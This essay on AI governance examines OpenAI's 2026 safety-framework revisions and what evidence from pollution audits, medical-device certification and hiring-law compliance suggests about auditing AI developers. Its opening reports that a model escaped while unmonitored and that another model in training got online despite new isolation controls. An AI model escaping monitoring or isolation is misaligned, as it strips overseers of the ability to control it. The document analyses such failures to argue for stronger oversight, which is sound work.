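On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios. The company's models were reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it wrote them. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's old monitoring rule needed revising because it concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new rule requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for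 any model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. Staff no longer have to guess which of those runs are dangerous, but they still have to judge whether a model is as capable as Sol.

OpenAI kept changing its rules that autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Monitoring for all use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | Wider monitoring for other models, and stronger isolation of research systems |
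| 1 September | Astra officially rated Critical, with stronger safeguards |
| 28 September | A call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues |
| 18 November | Separate safeguards for research, staff use and release; training offline |

These changes made the rules stricter. OpenAI used computing power for monitoring and accepted delays while it moved research to safer systems. This is evidence against the charge that companies always loosen their rules once the rules start to constrain them.

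The August controls did not stop a model in training from getting online on 20 September. OpenAI had designed them so that one compromised system would not give a model access to the internet, but was still introducing them at the time. A new rule can look sufficient until a model finds the part that engineers have not finished, so there is good reason to test new controls by attacking them before relying on them.

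The way OpenAI published the changes would make an audit difficult. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, so an auditor checking which rules applied on 20 September would have had to combine the April 2025 framework with several later posts. Posts are quick to publish, and OpenAI's gave clear reasons, but a company can also use a post to abandon a rule without issuing a changelog. Larkmoor could publish an urgent rule in a post, provided it adds the rule to its framework within 30 days.

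Reviews should cover the people who carry out a process as well as its written text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. A reviewer could settle the question by asking who held each of the team's duties in June and who held them in August.

The rule for halting development at the Critical level is probably the most important thing to check in a rewritten framework. A model has now reached that level, so dropping the rule would support the critics. Requiring proof that the safeguards work would answer their criticism.

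### Rules that expire

Most company rules stay in force until somebody remembers to change them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) proposes that every document governing an AI system should state which events invalidate it, how long it stays valid otherwise, and who must start the renewal. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where engineers must requalify a software tool used in certification if a change affects what its results can prove. If only the tool's surroundings change, the applicant must show that the qualification still holds.

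Zietsman claims that no current AI governance instrument has such an expiry declaration. That seems a little too sweeping, because the Code already requires signatories to list the conditions that would undermine a Model Report's conclusions. Zietsman also bases the proposal on his own framework for judging such documents, so he has some interest in its adoption. But the basic idea is sound, because it makes managers defend an old rule instead of leaving it alone.

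If Larkmoor's incident procedure expired before anyone renewed it, the duty engineer would have no procedure to follow. An expired procedure should therefore stay in force, but new releases should wait until it is renewed. Managers who want to launch then have a reason to finish the review on time.

### Keeping rules stable enough to audit

Frequent revision makes rules harder to audit. Suppose Larkmoor changes its rule for approving access to model weights three times in 2028, leaving the auditor with four versions to check. To rule out a 5% fault rate, she needs about 59 approvals for each version, or roughly 236 in total, instead of the 59 she would need if the rule had not changed. With a rare event such as a release, she would have only two or three cases per version and could conclude very little.

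Larkmoor can reduce the problem by splitting its rules into a slow part and a fast part. The slow part covers who can refuse a release, what staff must record and how they change a rule, and it changes once a year unless something serious happens. The fast part contains test questions, filter settings and lists of known attacks, which engineers may update weekly as long as they log each change. The auditor can check the slow part against a single text, then check whether the weekly changes followed the procedure.

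But a company could hide an important decision in the part that can be revised quickly. Raising the biology limit from 50 to 80 changes only one number, yet it could let a dangerous model through. Any change that loosens a safety limit should therefore go through the full procedure. Engineers can still tighten a limit the same day.

If adding a rule takes an afternoon and removing one takes two months, useless rules will accumulate, and staff will start to ignore the useful ones too. Companies may also promise less in the first place. Larkmoor can limit these problems by having every emergency rule expire after, say, 12 months unless someone shows that it still helps. It can also be unclear whether a change makes a process stricter. Engineers may respond faster to a monitor that raises fewer alerts if fewer of them are false, even though the change looks like a loosening. Replaying past incidents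 through both settings would help to settle which is stricter.

The bodies that write public standards face the same choice, but they revise their standards much less often. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, may not get its first routine review until late 2028. Over five years, Larkmoor will have released more than 40 versions. A certifier can demand controls for a new kind of risk only if the standard or the company's own risk assessment mentions it.

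Legislators have started to require regular reviews. From January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must report every year on safety incidents and recommend any updates to the act. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates each year to the definitions that decide which models and developers the state's law covers. In both states, the recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

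OpenAI has also called for policy that develops "openly and repeatedly", with basic safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities grow. A developer could use the promise of later rules to argue against strict ones today. Legislators could guard against that by writing initial limits into the law and letting a regulator tighten them within stated bounds. The regulator would first have to publish its reasons and give companies time to comment. Loosening the limits would require a vote of the legislature.

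## How such checks fail, and what the evidence shows

There is hardly any direct evidence yet on whether the checks required by AI laws change what frontier AI companies do. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and developers will not need an auditor until 2028. Other industries have used certificates and outside auditors for decades, and researchers have measured how some of those systems went wrong. The best experiment involved factories in western India.

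### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the auditors were private firms that the plants hired and paid. They visited each plant three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

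Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when plants lose control over who audits them. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes over two years:

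- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers' figures. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

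The higher fee was meant to cover the cost of the work. At the lower fee of 24,000 rupees, an auditor who took every sample and had it tested in a laboratory would usually have lost money, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked some plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know that this could happen. The comparison showed how often each group of auditors had reported a plant as clean when it was not:

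| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | about 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors in the old system placed 73% of their boiler dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading avoids a penalty without looking suspiciously good. In the new system the share was 39%, but the engineers found only 14% at the same plants, so some false reporting continued.

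Several audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully on plants that had not chosen it, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is the research network the four researchers belong to. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

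The researchers introduced the four changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor might still take a bribe if nobody rechecked her work, and even with rechecks she would gain from a reputation for leniency if plants still did the hiring. Gujarat adopted most of the package statewide in 2015. 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, lists the adopted parts as random allocation, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors. Software now assigns auditors, so officials can't steer a friendly one to a favoured plant.

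Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, and frontier AI differs in two ways that matter. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but two people could honestly disagree about whether Larkmoor's chief risk officer is free to refuse a release. Gujarat's regulator also often punished plants when it had evidence against them, and a truthful audit of Larkmoor would change less if nobody acted on it.

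### What Illinois leaves in the developer's hands

An act of the Illinois General Assembly bans financial interests between developer and auditor, and fees that depend on the audit's result. The ban on contingent fees is useful, since plants in Gujarat could make payment depend on a favourable report. But an Illinois developer still picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire her again. The act doesn't limit how many consecutive years a developer can use the same auditor, and it doesn't provide for rechecks. It is weaker than the Gujarat experiment on both points, and the lack of a limit on years makes it weaker in that respect than even the old Gujarat system, which failed.

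Defenders of this arrangement usually rely on auditors' concern for their reputations, but *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026), a legal study of the firms that check AI companies, explains why that concern often fails to prevent bad audits in finance. An auditor with many clients should have more to lose from one false report than she could gain by pleasing one client. However, investors may never find out that she missed something, and one client's fees can outweigh her wider reputation, especially if she also sells that client consulting. Some firms may even find it profitable to be known as accommodating.

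These conditions look worse in frontier AI, where there are few clients. If Larkmoor pays its auditor's firm $1.5 million a year and the firm earns $4 million in total, a quarrel with Larkmoor could cost the firm more than a third of its income. Outsiders would also struggle to spot the auditor's mistakes, because the evidence is confidential and a weak control may cause no harm for years.

Some scholars of finance would make gatekeepers pay for the harm they fail to prevent, even if they took reasonable care. Langenbucher argues that this strict liability would not transfer well to AI, and would rely on three other measures:

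- Auditors would need accreditation and would follow independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies.
- Each client would have a body like a company's audit committee, with people who can translate between engineers, lawyers and managers.
- Auditors would publish their methods and standards in general terms, and issue a short certificate or score for each client.

The published methods would help a buyer compare auditors. A short score is riskier because it could hide a narrow scope as easily as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can. None of the three would stop a developer from choosing the most agreeable of several accredited firms.

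Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. Brundage and colleagues would also make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, and they want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

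The American reform left companies paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not include this requirement. An overseer of this kind can provide the rechecks from the Gujarat package, but not the random assignment of auditors or their payment from a central pool.

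Illinois could add random assignment of auditors and rechecks of their work before its first audits. Each large developer would pay a fixed fee to the state, which would choose its auditor at random from an accredited list for a three-year term. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests. If she wrongly passed one control, there would be a 20% chance that the second team rechecked it. If she wrongly passed five, the chance that it rechecked at least one would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. She could lose her accreditation if a recheck exposed an error.

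Developers would object that this exposes their secrets to firms they did not choose, and that a random auditor may not understand their systems. Both are real drawbacks. The three-year term limits the number of firms that see the secrets, and the state could let a developer reject one name for a stated conflict of interest. The Gujarat results seem strong enough to justify a trial, although nobody can promise that false reports would fall by 80%, as they did there.

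### Plans that may stay on paper

An honest auditor can do little if the rules only require a company to write a plan. Massachusetts, for example, does not require firms to carry out their plans for reducing toxic chemical use, even after a certified planner has approved them. Such rules may produce only paperwork.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants to compare plants in the fourteen states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s with plants in other states. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants under the rules. Those plants were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. This is the best evidence that requiring firms to plan can change their conduct even when the law leaves the content of the plan to them.

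However, the plants reported their own releases, and only above certain thresholds. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* summarises a companion paper from the same project on how this affected the figures in Massachusetts. Up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases there may have come from plants that dropped below a threshold and stopped reporting. Ranking plants into four groups by their reported releases could put a plant in the wrong group 45% of the time.

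Suppose plants must report a chemical only if they use at least 10,000 pounds of it a year. A plant uses 10,100 pounds one year and releases 1,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 980. Its releases have fallen by 2%, but the public data show a fall to zero. The 40% figure means that a fall in reported releases is weak evidence of a fall in harm. It concerns the overall decline in one state, though, so it does not mean that 40% of the effect Bennear found is false.

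California will publish totals of critical safety incidents from 2027, and the same problem could appear there. If the count fell from 20 to 12, developers might have become safer, or their lawyers might have become better at arguing that an event fell outside the definition. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a measure that developers do not control, such as attacks recorded by the victims. A study like Bennear's is not yet possible for AI because there is no agreed unit for the risk a frontier developer creates, whereas toxic releases can be measured by weight.

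### Whether certified firms do better

Many more studies compare firms that hold a management certificate with firms without one. Most of the environmental studies concern ISO 14001, which requires a firm to set environmental goals, assign responsibility, check its progress and correct its faults. Like ISO/IEC 42001, which has a similar structure, it sets no minimum level of performance.

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) tabulates 16 earlier studies that measured pollution or energy use instead of asking managers for their opinions. The results are split:

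| Finding about certified firms or plants | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance | 7 | 3,709 US plants: larger cuts in toxic emissions |
| No significant difference | 6 | 7,899 US plants over seven years: no link with better performance |
| Better on one measure only | 1 | 37 plants in Quebec: less of one water pollutant, but not of another |
| Worse performance | 1 | 2,690 South Korean plants: lower energy efficiency |
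| No uncertified plants for comparison | 1 | 264 US plants: 75% cut toxic emissions after certification |

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* studies 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. Companies that certified a larger share of their sites used less energy per unit of output, emitted less and relied more on renewable energy. Their non-renewable energy was no cleaner. The analysis accounts for each company's past performance, which makes it more careful than a simple comparison of two averages, but it cannot fully replace an experiment.

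*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared employers certified to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar uncertified ones in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The certified employers were more likely to survive, and those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Even a small fall in injuries is notable because ISO 9001 covers product consistency, not workplace safety. However, these differences may partly reflect better management at the certified firms, which rarely shows up in company data.

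*Cause and Effect?* (Dick, Heras and Molina-Azorín, 2008), a study of ISO 14001 and financial performance, distinguishes the effect of the certificate (the treatment effect) from the effect of better firms choosing to get certified (the selection effect). The review *Benefits of the ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 standards* lists selection among the subjects that need more research.

Selection can make an ineffective certificate look effective, because careful providers may be more likely to get it. Suppose 100 careful AI providers have two serious incidents a year each, and 100 careless ones have six. If 80 of the careful providers and 20 of the careless ones get a certificate that has no effect, the certified providers will average 2.8 incidents a year and the uncertified ones 5.2. Certified providers would then have 46% fewer incidents, but making the certificate compulsory would not reduce the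 total.

The certificate in this example could still help a buyer find a careful provider, whatever made that provider careful. It stops helping once every provider must have one, so studies of voluntary certificates may not support making them compulsory.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. If providers seek a certificate after a bad year to reassure their customers, they may look worse than the others even when the work of getting certified improves them. This may explain some of the null results for ISO 14001, while others come from small samples. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* also distinguishes firms that build the standard into their daily work from firms that adopt it symbolically, getting the certificate but changing very little.

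There are too few frontier developers to learn much from comparing those that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with those that do not. Comparing providers of high-risk systems is more promising because there are thousands of them. When the EU's rules for hiring tools start to apply in December 2027, national authorities will not be able to inspect every provider in the first year. They could choose at random which providers to inspect first, then test the tools of inspected and uninspected providers a year later. If the inspected providers' tools ranked applicants more fairly, the inspections would be the likely reason. The authorities have to choose some order anyway, so choosing at random would add little work.

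Research on checking AI processes has not yet shown that a good process leads to good outcomes. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure that covers both how people built a system and what it does. An outside examiner interviews everyone involved, from managers to users, and rates the work against a table of good practice. They tried it on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and asked six experts for their views. The procedure was usable in both places and turned up problems specific to each system. Kim and colleagues say they did not try to show that a good process causes good outcomes, which would take long studies across several fields.

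### A certificate for implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system and implant design, so PIP could put the CE marking on its implants. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. By the time French inspectors found out in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

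According to the EU's Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier, TÜV, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors came. PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, so comparing the two figures could have exposed the fraud.

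The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. The body had to act only if it had evidence that the product might not comply. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris nevertheless found TÜV negligent. TÜV has maintained that it did what the rules required and that PIP deceived it too. Both claims may be true, since an auditor can follow a procedure that any determined fraudster could get round.

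This one case shows that a certifier can visit a firm for ten years and miss a fault in the main ingredient, but it cannot show how often certified firms cheat. The EU tightened its rules in response. Since 2017, its medical device regulation has called for surprise audits of every manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, including tests of samples.

The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies includes periodic audits and lets the body run extra tests during them, but it does not require surprise visits. An AI provider could show auditors one product and sell another more easily than PIP did. Larkmoor could submit its best model for assessment, then have its software send 30% of customers' requests to a smaller, cheaper model at busy hours. The auditor would still find everything in order on the assessed server.

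Serving customers a different model from the one assessed is also easier to catch. An auditor can open an ordinary customer account under another name, send a few hundred test prompts at different times of day, and compare the answers with those of the assessed model. She can also compare the number of requests with the bill for computing, much as TÜV could have compared the amount of gel with the number of implants. If the assessed model needs about one processor-hour for every 1,000 requests, 90 million requests should take about 90,000 processor-hours. If Larkmoor used only 66,000, then another model answered many of the requests or the published figures are wrong. Neither test requires a visit, so notified bodies could do both several times a year.

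### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must get a yearly independent audit comparing how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. This is very close to the check one would want for Larkmoor's hiring tool.

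In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search employers' websites for audit results, as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit that the students could find.

The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report uses no software, uses software that the law does not cover, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" for this reason.

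Employers have more incentive to stay silent than to disclose their results. An audit that shows a large gap between men and women could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer with such a result has good reason to decide that a person really makes its decisions. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The responsible city department received two complaints in two years, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The department found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible ones at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools went to the wrong place. Few applicants know that software has ranked them, and those who suspect it would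 have had difficulty reaching the people who enforce the law.

A count of published reports can show how visible a law is, but not whether the audits made hiring fairer or whether the tools without published reports were worse. To find out how many employers broke the law, someone would need the power to ask each of them what software it uses. The city could learn much of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file one line a year, either confirming that it uses a covered tool and providing the audit, or stating that it doesn't and explaining why. This would also help enforcement, because a false statement would be easier to punish than a missing report.

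Compliance with frontier AI laws is easier to check because journalists and officials can name most of the companies that ought to comply. AIAL could list 46 models that lacked a training-data summary because the models were public. Europe's rules for hiring tools will be more like New York's, where it is harder for outsiders to tell who ought to comply. An authority that waits for complaints from rejected applicants will probably receive very few.

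### Whether AI developers keep to their own frameworks

Most outside assessments of AI developers measure what companies publish, since outsiders can rarely see anything else. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises they had made to the US government starting in 2023. On average, companies earned a little over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

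A company that scores zero on security could be protecting its weights badly, or protecting them well and publishing nothing about it. Some secrecy about defences is sensible. The score is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can check the promise than of whether the company kept it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The grades measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether companies follow them, so a company could raise its grade by making promises it later breaks.

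Some critics have accused developers of breaking specific commitments. TechCrunch, Time and Fortune reported these three disputes:

| Model | Complaint | Company's reply | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge, because it published safety information only weeks after it made the model available | Google had kept its commitments and tested the model thoroughly, and the first version was experimental | How much testing Google had finished by the first day |
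| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | OpenAI released it without a safety report | It was not a frontier model, so it did not need a separate report | Whether OpenAI's tests supported that judgement |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required for a model with High cyber capability, and so had broken California's law | The safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI did not think it could, and the framework's wording was ambiguous | How well the model worked on its own in OpenAI's tests |

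In all three cases, the company and its critics largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether a rule applied to it, as employers and applicants might in New York. Ambiguous wording helped the company each time, because the company had written the rule and was the first to interpret it. The critics' case against Google looks fairly strong, since people were already using the "experimental" model. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to judge without the test results, though an auditor who had them could probably settle it in a week.

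The clearest evidence of broken rules has come from the companies themselves. Anthropic disclosed its own late evaluations, and METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it access. A table that ranked developers by known breaches would therefore put the most candid companies at the bottom, and Larkmoor could rank first by never looking for breaches.

There is some evidence that the frameworks can constrain developers. OpenAI put stronger safeguards on its Astra model after rating it Critical, and accepted delays to the model's training. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing break-in and might have taken the same steps without a framework.

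A better test would choose the promises before anyone knows the results. At the start of 2028, an auditor could list 20 checkable promises from each developer's framework, such as "outside testers will have 14 days", and look for records of each one at the end of the year. Developers that made fewer than 20 would have to say so. This would give a rate of kept promises for each company, with vagueness counted separately, instead of a collection of scandals. The audits in Illinois could produce these rates if the auditors agreed on a common format.

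### Too few auditors, and no standard to audit against

All the remedies above need qualified people. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use. Frontier AI has no such surplus of auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of auditors without a loss of quality, which is difficult because developers want to hire the same experts. Langenbucher describes a market in which large accounting firms, small technical specialists and publicly accredited bodies are starting to offer checks. An audit of Larkmoor needs both the accounting firms' skill in testing controls and the specialists' knowledge of what a model can do.

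Some of the auditor shortage depends on when audits are scheduled. Suppose ten developers each need five auditors for five months. If every audit starts in January, the developers need 50 auditors at once and none from June. If the audits are spread evenly over the year, about 21 people could do them all. The Illinois act requires an audit every year but does not tie it to the calendar year, so developers could agree to stagger their dates.

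Auditors also lack an agreed standard for what counts as enough evidence. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give outsiders confidential access under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about Larkmoor's monitoring because one thinks it should catch 90% of forbidden actions and the other 99%. The rechecks in Gujarat worked because the engineers used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors. Without common procedures, a state would not know which of two disagreeing AI auditors to discipline.

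Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for studies of how good the audits are. In one such study, which could start now, two teams would get the same access to the same developer and separately judge the same 30 controls. Lawmakers could rely on a single audit with some confidence if the teams agreed on 27 of them. Agreement on only 18 would be not much better than tossing a coin for each control, and the money would then be better spent on writing the standard first. The study would need only one willing developer and about ten auditors, and could be finished before the first Illinois audit begins.
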